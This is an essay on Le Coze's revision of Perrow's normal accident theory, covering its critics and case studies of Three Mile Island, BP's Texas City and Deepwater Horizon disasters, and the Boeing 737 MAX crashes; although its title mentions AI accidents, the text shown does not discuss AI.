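# Le Coze's "Post Normal Accident" and Its Application to AI Accidents

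## Perrow's theory of normal accidents and its critics, 1984 to 2014

Jean-Christophe Le Coze is a safety researcher at Ineris, the French institute for industrial environment and risks. In his book *Post Normal Accident* (2020), he sets out to revise the American sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 theory that some technologies will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them. Perrow looked for the cause mainly in the technical design of the plant, while Le Coze looks to company strategy, networks of firms and the world economy.

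Perrow came to the subject by preparing a paper for the presidential commission that investigated the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. At the time, investigators mostly blamed accidents on an operator's mistake or a broken part, and the usual remedy was more training or another backup device. Perrow thought this remedy could not work in some plants, and that extra safety devices might even make matters worse.

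### Complexity and coupling

In *Normal accidents* (1999, first published in 1984), Perrow says that anything in a plant can fail: design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies or environment. Engineers therefore build in backups, which cope well enough with single failures. Problems arise when two or more small failures affect one another in a way that nobody planned or foresaw. Perrow calls a system's tendency to produce such surprises interactive complexity.

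One of Perrow's examples is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which scraped a submerged wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, ran past a shaft seal into the engine room, evaporated there and exploded. Nobody had intended the cargo to interact with the engines, but the two were close together. Feedback loops and components that serve several others can create similar hidden links, and instruments that measure a condition only indirectly make these links harder to see.

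In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot wait, the steps must follow a fixed order, only one method leads to the product, and there is little spare equipment or staff. Designers have to think of every buffer in advance, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can improvise buffers when they need them.

Perrow worried about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity keeps operators from understanding what is happening, and tight coupling lets damage spread before they can find out. He called the result a normal accident, or system accident. He used "normal" to mean inevitable, not necessarily frequent, and compared such accidents to death, which is normal even though each person dies only once.

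### Three Mile Island, step by step

A reactor like the one at Three Mile Island has two separate water circuits. The first carries heat from the core to the steam generators, where the heat turns water in the second circuit into steam that drives the turbine.

The accident began in the second circuit. According to the American Nuclear Society, operators trying to clean a condensate polisher, which purifies the water, tripped the pumps that feed the steam generators, and the safety system then shut down the turbine. Perrow writes in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that the trigger was probably a faulty check valve that let water into the polisher system. Staff had noticed the fault before and had tried unsuccessfully to correct it.

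Backup pumps should then have supplied water to the steam generators, but two closed valves blocked the flow. Workers had closed them for a routine test and forgotten to reopen them. Perrow calls this the most blatant operator error of the day, though it was reportedly not an important cause of the accident. Operators testified that, with one or two thousand valves in the plant, one or two would sometimes be out of position for no good reason. The design also left little time to respond, because the steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes.

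Pressure now rose in the first circuit. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* describes how a relief valve opened to let off steam, as designed. But the valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. A light in the control room, installed after an earlier failure of the same valve, indicated that it was closed. The light registered only the signal sent to the valve, not its actual position.

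Emergency pumps began to force water in at high pressure. The operators saw two conflicting readings. Pressure in the core was low, but pressure in the pressurizer, the vessel that regulates the circuit, was high and climbing. No instrument measured the water level in the core directly, and steam there made the other readings misleading. The operators recognised the danger that the pressurizer would fill completely, which can damage the system, so they cut the emergency flow to about half, leaving the core without enough coolant.

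Someone who arrived about two hours into the accident saw what the others had missed. The loss of water stopped once staff closed a block valve, according to the National Academies. By the end, more than half the core had melted. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on the theory, Perrow (2001) counts four failures, three of which had happened before. The staff could easily have handled any of the four alone.

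There had been a warning in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators there also cut back the emergency flow. That reactor was running at about nine percent of capacity and was not damaged. An engineer at Babcock and Wilcox, which built both reactors, wrote a memo urging the company to alert its customers, and colleagues passed it around for well over a year without making a decision. The presidential commission saw this as a failure of communication, but Perrow disagreed, because the regulator received about 2,000 reports of significant events a year and the value of this warning became clear only after the accident. Some of the company's experts had also feared that following the memo's advice would fill the pressurizer. The new instructions that the company sent out after the accident proved dangerous at another plant within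 months, and the revised version was closer to the original instructions.

### The matrix and the policy conclusion

Perrow arranged whole industries on a chart with interactions along one side and coupling along the other.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear power plants |
| **Loose coupling** | The post office | Universities |

A failure in a dam is easy to understand but may be impossible to stop. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but someone can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can retract a bad decision. The post office has neither problem to any great degree. Of the four, only the nuclear plant has both. Perrow cautioned that even there most interactions are linear and visible, so the difference between systems is one of degree.

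The top right cell also presents managers with a dilemma. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, treats it as central to the argument. Tight coupling requires central control because the response has to be fast and coordinated, but complex interactions require decentralised control because only the people beside the equipment can make sense of an unusual combination of faults. If no organisation can be centralised and decentralised at once, better management will not remove the risk.

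Perrow distinguished system accidents from component failure accidents, in which one or more parts fail and the consequences follow an expected sequence. Component failure accidents are far more common, and he considered them preventable. For system accidents in technologies that could kill hundreds of people at once, he saw three options: abandon the technology, scale it back sharply, or redesign it with simpler interactions and looser coupling. In 1984 he listed nuclear power and nuclear weapons among the technologies to abandon. Perrow's 2001 article also recommends milder measures, such as making owners bear the cost of accidents and moving plants away from cities.

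### Organisations that seldom fail

The first organised challenge to Perrow's theory came from Berkeley. A few years after his book, the political scientist Todd La Porte and colleagues noticed that some organisations ran hazardous technology with far fewer accidents than the literature led them to expect. *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011) lists the cases they studied: the American air traffic control system, the electricity company Pacific Gas and Electric, two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and, later, the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Three senior researchers went to sea on the carriers for five to ten days at a time over three years.

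They and later members of the school credited these organisations' records to technical expertise, a high priority for safety and a constant suspicion that existing precautions would not be enough. They also disputed Perrow's dilemma, arguing that an organisation could keep a strict hierarchy for routine work and, in an emergency, let whoever understood the problem best decide.

The selection of cases limits what this research can prove. Bourrier acknowledges that the group picked organisations it already believed to be highly reliable and never meant to draw a large sample. Gene Rochlin, one of its members, disliked calling them highly reliable and would have preferred "reliability-seeking", because the team was describing the organisations' efforts and had not measured their performance against a fixed standard.

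Perrow's answer relied on the political scientist Scott Sagan, who in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) used both theories to examine accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. Sagan found the high reliability account inadequate, because group interests within and between the organisations had weakened training and kept people from learning from accidents. Perrow took this as a further reason why accidents in such systems are inevitable. The evidence is less decisive than that, because, as Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), a long list of near misses with no accidental detonation can be evidence either that the system was lucky or that it was well defended. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that by bringing in interest groups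 and power, Perrow's allies had replaced the theory rather than expanded it.

A better defence of Perrow's theory is that the Berkeley cases were never counterexamples. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled, dividing the airspace into sectors with limited contact and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert planes. Perrow said much the same of air traffic control, and on this reading its record supports his advice to loosen the coupling.

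### Vague concepts and the problem of testing

That defence can be made to fit any safety record, a weakness Perrow had seen himself. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, he conceded that he might have inferred a system's place on the chart from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. In his example, if air traffic control has few accidents, it "must" be loosely coupled, and the analyst then looks for evidence.

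Hopkins, too, called the concepts ill-defined. The engineers object in more detail that Perrow gives examples and a long list of features instead of a definition, and that he assigns a single position to an entire industry although designs within it differ. Perrow himself reports that Canadian reactors are said to be more forgiving than American ones. Safety measures also need not add complexity, because a designer can remove a hazard instead of adding a backup.

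Leveson and colleagues argue less convincingly when they compare the chart with accident rates. They note that aircraft, in the dangerous corner, rarely crash, while mining, in a safer one, has always killed people. But Perrow predicted a particular kind of accident in the dangerous corner, not a high number of them, and he expected mines to have component failures. They also cite refineries and chemical plants as examples of dangerous "manufacturing", but Perrow classed chemical plants with the complex, tightly coupled systems.

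Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, doubt that any observation could refute the theory. A plant may run for fifty years without a system accident and still have one tomorrow. Analysts can also often count the same event as a system accident or not, depending on where they draw the system's boundary. Silvast and Kelman would still keep teaching the theory because, they argue, society does not act as though it were true, even if it is a truism.

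Perrow answered the charge that his theory was untestable by describing a test, which would define the concepts more rigorously, apply them to systems outside the book, and vary the placements. Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker attempted this for the petroleum industry in 1999, and Perrow reported that their work measured complexity and coupling effectively and supported the theory. Their work covers only one industry and doesn't address the boundary problem. Perrow's 2001 article gives mixed answers to that problem. When the computer failures feared for the year 2000 stayed isolated, he accepted that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought, and concluded that the theory suits single, hard-wired systems such as a plant or an aircraft. But he also accepted in the same article that a whole field of organisations can have a system accident.

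### How many accidents does it explain?

Hopkins first objected, in 1999, that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents and so has little to offer policy. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), he argued that the theory's central case was not a normal accident and explained it by management failures. This type of explanation stresses how information moves through a company and, he added, protects front-line operators from unfair blame as effectively as Perrow's theory does.

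The history of the Davis-Besse memo lends considerable support to such an account. Babcock and Wilcox had a specific description of the fault and of the wrong response to it, and some of its engineers pressed for a warning. Perrow argues persuasively that nobody can act on 2,000 reports a year, but people who understood this memo had already singled it out. His stronger point is that the experts disagreed about the right instruction and that operators could not easily tell which kind of leak they faced.

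The sociologist John Downer gives the fullest defence of the theory's limited scope in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010). He accepts that normal accidents are few and treats the concept as an ideal type, useful even where particular cases are disputed. Most research on disasters assumes that there was a warning and that somebody could have heeded it. In a normal accident, the contributing faults look like the thousands of others that a working plant tolerates every day, so nobody can single them out beforehand. Hopkins complains that the theory offers little on prevention. Downer values it for showing that some accidents cannot be prevented, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to build a plant.

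Perrow conceded that his definition of a system accident excludes most of the famous disasters. He did not count the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* or the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, because in his view designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. He argued that preventable accidents persist because of production pressure, investigations that look no further than the operator, and arrangements that let companies shift risk onto the public. He thought global competition, privatisation and deregulation were making the pressure worse. He noted that American petrochemical companies gave the riskiest maintenance work to poorly trained contract workers, whose deaths were left out of the industry's safety statistics.

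That explanation relies little on complexity and coupling. *1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Le Coze, 2015) revisits the book thirty years after it appeared and separates its technological thesis from a second one about organisations and power.

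## Le Coze's rereading of Perrow and the role of company leaders, 2015 to 2020

In his 2015 article, Le Coze credits Perrow's prediction but disputes his explanation. Perrow published his book before Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of *Challenger*, and catastrophes have continued since, so Le Coze finds its message as compelling as ever. He objects to the book's technological determinism, the idea that a technology's design largely determines what happens to the people who run it. In his view, critics had already shown that this idea is too narrow to explain events that are social in nature. He thinks the book's second thesis may be its most valuable contribution.

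Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues (2019) say in a footnote to *HRO and RE* that Perrow is widely misread as caring only about technological structures, and they cite Hopkins as an example of this misreading. Perrow placed universities and the post office on the same chart as reactors, and in 2001 he described the company at Three Mile Island as one that had not tried hard to prevent accidents. The charge of determinism fits his argument about system accidents better than it fits the book as a whole.

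### Four reasons to call an accident normal

Le Coze's book *Trente ans d'accidents* (2016), published in Portuguese as *Trinta anos de acidentes* ("Thirty years of accidents"), starts from a feeling of déjà vu. He pairs disasters of the 1980s with later ones: Chernobyl with Fukushima, the Piper Alpha oil platform with Deepwater Horizon, and *Challenger* with *Columbia*. He admits that the pairing is a little artificial, since each industry has its own history. But he wonders why accidents still happen after three decades of safety research, and whether models based on 1980s companies suit today's companies.

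In the last chapter, *O acidente “normal” na era das redes* ("The 'normal' accident in the age of networks"), he gives four reasons why an accident is normal.

1. Hazardous systems operate under technological, competitive, social and financial pressure. The people in charge have to balance safety against production, health, the environment and much else, often across several organisations.
2. Everyone adapts under uncertainty, and the uncertainty differs from job to job. Engineers are unsure how a design will behave, operators are unsure of the plant and its automation, and managers are unsure of markets and competitors. Their separate adjustments add up to effects that are hard to anticipate.
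3. Nobody has a complete view of the whole. Human reasoning is limited, causes are tangled, and a single accident does not prove which of a company's arrangements was unsafe. Le Coze calls this last point the underdetermination of safety by the event.
4. The limits of safe operation are probably much vaguer than many companies and public bodies are willing to admit.

These reasons change the meaning of Perrow's word "normal". Le Coze proposes that it should now mean "expected" instead of "unforeseeable", because another disaster no longer surprises anyone. An accident that experts had warned about can be normal in his sense if the organisation that received the warning was unable to act on it. Perrow would have classed many such accidents as preventable.

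The wider meaning makes it harder to single out particular dangers. Perrow's chart, though vague, was meant to help governments decide which technologies to worry about. Almost any large company works under pressure and uncertainty, so Le Coze's four reasons can't be used to predict which one will have the next disaster, and he doesn't claim they can. He insists on a separate analysis of each company, because companies differ in how much they contract out, how far they have computerised and how closely outsiders watch them.

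### Two theses and an unofficial theorist

Le Coze (2020), in *Post Normal Accident*, returns to the idea that Perrow made more than one argument. The first chapter is titled "One Book, Two Theses (NA and na)". These labels are easy to misread because the 2015 article used "NA" only as an abbreviation for the title of Perrow's book, and the publisher's description of the 2020 book does not specify which thesis is "NA" and which is "na". The second chapter calls Andrew Hopkins "the Unofficial Theorist of NA".

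Hopkins's accident studies help explain that title, even though he attacked Perrow's theory as narrow and ill-defined. *An alternate view on safety* (Furness, 2018) reports that he began with the 1979 explosion at the Appin coal mine in Australia, which killed 14 people, and went on to write about a series of industrial disasters. One was the explosion at the Longford gas plant in Australia, which belonged to an Exxon company. *Safety and accident analysis* (2019) quotes his account of a decision to move the plant's engineers elsewhere. They were to monitor Longford from a distance, and operators were to telephone them when they felt the need. When the trouble began, no engineer was on site to recognise the danger. Technicians let warm oil back into a heat exchanger that had become extremely cold, the brittle metal cracked, and the escaping fuel exploded.

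Hopkins asked who had sent the engineers away and how that affected the plant over the following years, whereas Perrow might have focused on the unexpected contact between warm oil and cold metal.

Le Coze (2019), in *Storytelling or theory building?*, argues that there is a theory behind Hopkins's stories. In the 1970s and 1980s Hopkins drew on research into white-collar crime and on a Marxist view of law, and Le Coze calls the result a "white-collar crime accident model". Hopkins later moved to a more practical sociology of organisations. His books follow the same sequence of description, assumption, explanation, comparison and recommendation, and then he considers what would have happened if people had acted differently. The theory is normative, in that it includes a view of how a company should be run.

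Hopkins shared Perrow's interest in power and production pressure. Both thought investigators stopped too soon when they blamed the operator, and both looked at who gained from taking the risk. Hopkins rejected complexity and coupling as an explanation, but he developed this side of Perrow's work further than Perrow did.

Hopkins argues that in organisations "structure creates culture", so a company that wants its staff to take safety seriously should start with who reports to whom, and in particular give its safety experts authority at the centre. In *Hopkins' view of structure and culture (one step closer to strategy)*, Le Coze says Hopkins simplifies in places but values the argument because it lets safety researchers criticise top management's decisions directly. He wants to go further and study strategy, since a company's structure usually follows from what its leaders are trying to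 achieve.

### Errors from the top

The third chapter of *Post Normal Accident* is named after errors from the top, which are strategic choices by senior leaders that degrade safety further down. A chief executive who abolishes an audit department affects every plant in the group, whereas an operator who opens the wrong valve usually affects only one. The effect of the operator's error may appear within minutes. After the audit department is abolished, years may pass before anything happens, and in the meantime the lower costs look like success.

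Le Coze had worked with this idea before 2020, though he may not have used the phrase. His 2016 book compares three companies of very different sizes, two of them little known.

| | Food-sector cooperative | Explosives manufacturer | BP |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size** | 250 people | 1,200 people | 85,000 people |
| **Event** | Silo fire | One major accident | Two disasters and several other accidents |
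| **Change from above** | New supervisory posts, to suit managers who lacked operating experience | New director without operating experience; work divided between two sites | Autonomous business units and more contracting |
| **Safety specialists** | Lost ground to the new posts | Lost influence to production | Lost their central position in the group |
| **Internal checks** | Overlapping and in conflict | Cross-audits within the group ended | Group audits ended |

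In each of the three companies, leaders reorganised the company for reasons of their own, and the people whose job was to object lost power. This suggests that the problem is not limited to giant oil companies. But Le Coze chose only companies that had already had an accident, so the comparison can't show how many others reorganised in the same way without one.

### BP, 2005 to 2010

The BP case also comes from the 2016 book. Le Coze relied on the official investigations, on Hopkins's books about Texas City and Deepwater Horizon, and on a history of the company by Tom Bergin, a former oil broker who became a Reuters journalist. Hopkins had examined the organisation and Bergin the executives. Le Coze connected their accounts by tracing the organisational faults Hopkins described to the strategy Bergin described.

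BP was in serious financial difficulty in the 1980s. John Browne, who became its head in the 1990s, thought the company was too centralised and too slow. He split it into business units and gave their managers a good deal of freedom as long as they met cost and profit targets. This model came from the car industry. Consultants had recommended it to oil companies for years, but no others had adopted it. Under Browne, BP stopped writing group-wide standards, abolished internal audits and gradually gave up its central engineering expertise. The units contracted out as much work as possible. Financial markets rewarded the savings, and management departments at Harvard and Stanford praised Browne's methods.

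The strategy reached the sites mainly through targets and bonuses. Headquarters could no longer see much of what happened inside the units and judged them by a few indicators. Safety counted for only a small percentage of managers' incentive pay, and the safety figures tracked injuries such as falls, which reveal little about corrosion or leaks. The units competed with one another, so managers had a reason to keep problems quiet, and headquarters no longer had a strong engineering department that might have looked for them.

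BP acquired the Texas City refinery when it bought Amoco in the late 1990s. It was the most complex refinery in the group and among the most troubled of BP's five US refineries. An assessment before the accident found that the site needed heavy investment. After serious incidents, managers there expressed alarm in reports and emails, and some believed a major accident was only a matter of time.

On 23 March 2005 operators were restarting a unit after maintenance. For three hours they fed flammable liquid into a separation column 52 metres tall without drawing any off, contrary to the standard procedure. The outgoing shift did not brief the next one clearly, and faulty instruments and alarms failed to show that the column was too full. Liquid overflowed into the pipe at the top, and the pressure opened the safety valves for six minutes. The liquid ran into a drum whose chimney was open to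 the air, a design from the 1950s. A flare would have burned the liquid off, but BP had never installed one there. The liquid shot out of the chimney and formed a cloud on the ground, which a truck parked about eight metres from the drum probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured nearly 180. All the dead worked for outside companies and were in or near temporary trailers that should not have stood so close.

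Several of these faults resulted from a lack of money and attention. The investigators found too few staff, inexperienced supervisors, poor maintenance and equipment that the company should have replaced decades earlier. None of this required the kind of unusual interaction that interested Perrow. A local manager could have moved the trailers, but only the group could have paid for the work the site needed.

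BP had other warnings. Its Thunder Horse platform tipped over in 2005 because of construction problems, and in 2006 a corroded pipeline leaked oil at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska. After the Texas City explosion, the company brought back an audit function, and Browne's successor, Tony Hayward, began to restore common standards. But about two years after the explosion, Hayward abolished the audit function. Cost-cutting resumed, managers' targets again gave little weight to safety, and investors were pleased with the results.

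On 20 April 2010 gas escaped from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people and causing an enormous oil spill. The project was late, and BP was paying rent on the rig for every extra day. The cement at the bottom of the well failed to seal it. The crew misread a pressure test that had shown signs of trouble, and did not react to the rising gas in time. The device that should have cut off the well also failed. Many of the mistakes involved dealings between companies, and Le Coze treats the accident partly as a failure of the network they formed. No single order from London explains the misread test. The link to headquarters is looser than at Texas City, and consists of the pressure of time and money and the absence of a strong central engineering voice.

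### Hindsight and responsibility

All this is easier to see afterwards. *How Complex Systems Fail*, a list of propositions about hazardous work, notes that after an accident people judge that someone took a bad gamble and forget that successful outcomes come from gambles too. The passage defends front-line workers, but an executive could use the same defence. Browne's gamble succeeded for years, and investors, journalists and governments complained little about it.

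Le Coze concedes much of this. An investigation has experts from many fields study one scenario, whereas managers face many possible scenarios with far fewer experts. Most of BP's units had no disaster. A similar structure with better indicators and incentives might have worked. The usual complaints about BP, such as the power of its executives, the influence of finance and the weakness of regulators, also apply to some degree to other oil companies that did not have one major accident after another. These concessions are hard to reconcile with *Globalization and high-risk systems*, where he calls BP the paradigmatic example of a new era in industrial safety. If BP's rivals faced the same global markets, globalisation alone cannot explain why BP did so much worse.

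The hindsight objection is strongest for the original decision to decentralise, although the other oil companies' refusal to follow suggests the danger was visible at the time. It is weaker for Texas City, where the warnings were in writing before anyone died. It is very weak for the decision to abolish the audit function again, because by then BP's leaders had 15 deaths and an investigation to learn from. Auditors might not have prevented Deepwater Horizon, since they might never have looked at a pressure test on one well, but abolishing their function could still have been a bad decision given the information available.

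Hopkins's method needs the same caution, because it relies on the written record of a disaster, which comes largely from people who already knew how it ended. Le Coze's *In the Footsteps of Turner* describes the method as "desktop ethnography" and contrasts it with the historical ethnography of the American sociologist Diane Vaughan.

A different defence of leaders is that if no one can understand a complex system well enough to prevent every accident, it seems unfair to blame the person at the top for one. Le Coze's third reason appears to support this, because a chief executive, like everyone else, lacks a complete view. Le Coze also writes that the people who received the Texas City warnings could not act on them in the context of the time, which comes close to excusing them.

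But BP's leaders created much of that context. They chose the targets and bonuses, and they removed the engineers and auditors who might have reported bad news to them. A leader who cannot foresee a particular explosion can still know that he is getting less information about his plants than before. Complexity makes that loss more serious, because a company that cannot predict its accidents depends more on people who notice small problems and have the standing to report them. On this reading, "errors from the top" are compatible with the lack of a global view. Leaders are to blame for how they dealt with their own ignorance, which does not imply that they caused each accident.

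Even well-informed leaders at BP's headquarters would have had trouble following events on Deepwater Horizon, because only seven of the hundred or so people on the rig worked for BP.

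## Accidents in networks of companies and at global scale, 2017 to 2023

Most of the others worked for contractors. Transocean owned and operated the rig, Halliburton supplied the cement, Cameron had made the device that should have cut off the well, and several more firms handled drilling mud, measurements and equipment. Halliburton's tests had cast doubt on the cement mixture, but according to *O acidente “normal” na era das redes*, Halliburton did not give BP enough information about them. BP and Transocean staff then discussed the pressure test together and accepted it. The fourth chapter of *Post Normal Accident* covers accidents like this, which Le Coze traces to changes in how companies have worked since the 1980s.

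### Six trends

Le Coze treats globalisation as the overall change and five other trends as parts of it. In *Globalization and high-risk systems* (2017), he argues that safety researchers should connect familiar topics such as outsourcing and standardisation to this larger change. The 2021 chapter *Globalisation and safety-critical systems in Europe* lists the five trends as digitalisation, externalisation, standardisation, financialisation and self-regulation.

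In the 1980s and 1990s, governments opened up trade and finance, sold state monopolies and deregulated industries. Cheaper transport and communications also made it practical to divide a job among companies on several continents. A firm can now send work wherever it finds skill or low wages, but it depends on people who may have learned different safety habits. People in aviation have told Le Coze that they worry about what "compliant" means in a country with a different approach to safety.

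When a company externalises work, colleagues become suppliers, and a supplier who hopes to win the next contract has a reason to keep bad news quiet. Coordination also gets harder. In one railway company, two branches hired contractors on different terms for the same project, and managers wondered what would happen when the contractors met on site. The French sociologist and economist Pierre Veltz, on whom Le Coze relies, says that large companies contract work out partly because a supplier is easier to pressure or drop than an in-house department.

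Financialisation is one cause of externalisation, because investors push companies to keep only their core business and contract out the rest. As with other errors from the top, any harm may take years to appear.

Companies that cannot watch one another's work rely on common standards and on auditors who check compliance. This can bring weak firms up to a known level. It also produces a lot of paperwork, and headquarters may no longer know what its own units are doing, as happened at BP. Veltz calls such units "black boxes".

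Self-regulation grew partly because detailed rules often fell behind the technology. Regulators now ask companies to analyse their own risks and show that they control them. A company usually knows its plant best, but it also has an interest in what the analysis concludes. In France, the operator of a hazardous plant must submit a safety case, and most operators pay a consulting firm to write it, often under pressure of time and price.

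Digitalisation makes much of this possible, since computers let a few operators run a plant from a distant control room and let headquarters monitor sites abroad. It also makes the people who write the software responsible for part of the plant's safety, even if they have never visited it.

It is unclear how much of Le Coze's 2020 book concerns digitalisation and financialisation. The publisher's description stresses globalisation and strategy but mentions neither of them, and they do not appear in the chapter titles. His articles from before and after the book treat both as parts of globalisation, so they are probably secondary topics in the book too. Citing the book as a theory of digital accidents therefore probably gives software more prominence than he did.

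### Network failure accidents

A network failure accident arises from relations within and between many organisations, such as owners, contractors, suppliers and regulators. Le Coze defines this category by where the failures come from, while Perrow sorted accidents by how the failures combined, so in principle either a component failure accident or a system accident could also be a network failure.

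The title of Le Coze's fourth chapter, "From Component to Network Failure Accidents", suggests that he is thinking mainly of the accidents Perrow considered preventable. The cement in BP's well was a failed component in Perrow's sense. Le Coze is interested in the fact that the people who had reason to doubt the cement and the people who relied on it worked for different companies.

Le Coze often calls these arrangements "networks of networks", a phrase he takes from the geographer Peter Dicken. Airbus, for instance, buys major aircraft parts from companies such as Thales and Liebherr, which have suppliers of their own.

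### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. *Cognitive, practical, organisational and regulatory safety challenges of a new era* (Le Coze, 2021) groups these crashes with the Grenfell Tower fire in London and the collapse of a Brazilian dam owned by the mining company Vale. Le Coze sees globalisation, digitalisation, externalisation and financialisation behind such events. Elsewhere he classes the MAX crashes as network failure accidents.

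The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS followed fixed rules written by engineers, used no machine learning, and in both crashes did what its specification required.

The problem was the specification of MCAS. Boeing first intended the software for rare manoeuvres at high speed, and it would act only if two kinds of measurement both met set conditions. When test flights showed that the aircraft also needed help at low speed, Boeing dropped one of the conditions and let MCAS move the tail about four times as far. MCAS then relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, a small vane on the nose that measures the angle of the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these vanes, but the software did not compare their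 readings.

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, in its 2019 final report, traced the Lion Air crash to a second-hand sensor. A repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated it by 21 degrees, and the investigators could not establish that the staff who fitted it the day before the crash had tested it successfully. MCAS, which the pilots' manual did not mention, reacted to the false reading by pushing the nose down. The pilots brought it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than twenty times, while the control column shook and the pilots also had to deal with warnings about speed and altitude.

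By the time of the second crash, Boeing had told airlines about the software. The Ethiopian crew cut the power to the motor that moves the tail, as the instructions required, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault for the false sensor reading. American and French investigators thought a bird had probably hit the sensor, and complained that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention in their report to how the crew managed the aircraft's speed.

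The case against the design holds under either explanation of the sensor fault, because a sensor on the outside of an aircraft will sometimes fail. The Indonesian report and *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the 2020 report of a US House of Representatives committee, show that nobody corrected the design in time because groups repeatedly lacked information that other groups had.

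| Information | Who had it | Who lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| In a 2012 simulator session, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS acted by mistake, with results the pilot judged catastrophic | Boeing | The US regulator, as far as the committee could find |
| MCAS had become stronger and worked at low speed | Boeing | The regulator's staff who decided on pilot training |
| The alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft | Boeing, from 2017 | Airlines and the regulator, until after the first crash |
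| Cutting the power to the tail motor had saved the same Lion Air aircraft on its previous flight | That flight's crew | The maintenance staff and the next crew |

The alert failed because a supplier's display software made it depend on an optional instrument that most airlines had not bought. Boeing decided to put off fixing the fault until a later software update. The Indonesian investigators thought a working alert might have helped maintenance staff find the bad sensor.

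The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had authorised selected Boeing employees to do much of the approval work on its behalf. They knew the aircraft better than most government engineers did, but Boeing paid their salaries. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a mistaken MCAS command within about four seconds. It therefore rated such an event in normal flight as "major" instead of "catastrophic", which allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor.

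Boeing also had a commercial reason to make MCAS look unimportant. It was trying to catch up with a more efficient Airbus, and it had told airlines that pilots of older 737s could move to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a million dollars per aircraft if the FAA insisted on such training. Describing a powerful new system in the manual could have led the FAA to require this training, and Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out.

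Le Coze goes further back, to Boeing's 1997 merger with its rival McDonnell Douglas. In his account, executives from McDonnell Douglas turned Boeing from an engineering company into a financial one and cut costs by outsourcing heavily and taking a light approach to certification. One of them, Harry Stonecipher, later said he had meant Boeing to be run like a business rather than a great engineering firm. Between 2013 and 2019, Boeing spent more than 40 billion dollars buying back its shares.

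This last part of the explanation is the weakest. The House committee found plenty of evidence that schedule and cost put pressure on the MAX programme, and the promise to Southwest directly links money to what Boeing told pilots. The link between share prices and the decision to use one sensor is harder to establish. Competition from Airbus would have created pressure even if Boeing's shareholders had been patient.

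Perrow's original theory applies to part of the case. MCAS linked a sensor to the tail in a way the Lion Air pilots did not know about, and it gave them very little time to respond, so from the cockpit the system was both complex and tightly coupled. But Boeing had built the link deliberately, and its own test had revealed the danger. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. The second crash was "normal" only in Le Coze's sense, as an accident people had reason to expect.

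### An ordinary chemical plant

Researchers study BP and Boeing because both companies had major accidents and investigators then opened their files. Le Coze has also spent a lot of time studying organizations where no major accident happened. Over about twenty years he has done 17 case studies, with more than 900 interviews and 160 days of observation.

In *Safety as a network, digital and global reality* (2022), Le Coze uses one of these cases, a chemical plant, to show how global trends affect work on the shop floor. His ethnographic method involves watching people at work over long periods and interviewing them about daily operations and incidents, which can reveal gradual changes that an accident investigation would miss.

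At this plant, a new corporate strategy led to more automation, more contracting and a different organisational structure. Standards and bureaucratic work increased. The parent group and the regulator supervised the plant more closely, and the plant's boundaries became less clear. These changes also affected people's daily work, how they saw their profession, whom they dealt with and who had the power to decide. Le Coze's 2021 chapter describes similar changes over about ten years at a medium-sized chemical company.

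The study supports Le Coze's claim that the trends arrive together. A researcher who looked only at the new computers, or only at the contractors, would have missed that one strategy had brought in both. However, a study of one plant, with no comparison site, can't show whether the changes made a serious accident more or less likely. Closer supervision might have caught problems that would have gone unnoticed when the plant was more independent.

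### Networks that run safely

Le Coze himself provides the best evidence against a simple reading of the thesis. Aviation, nuclear power, railways and offshore oil all depend heavily on contractors, and most of the time they run safely. He even describes networks as positively correlated with process safety, the prevention of explosions, crashes and large releases.

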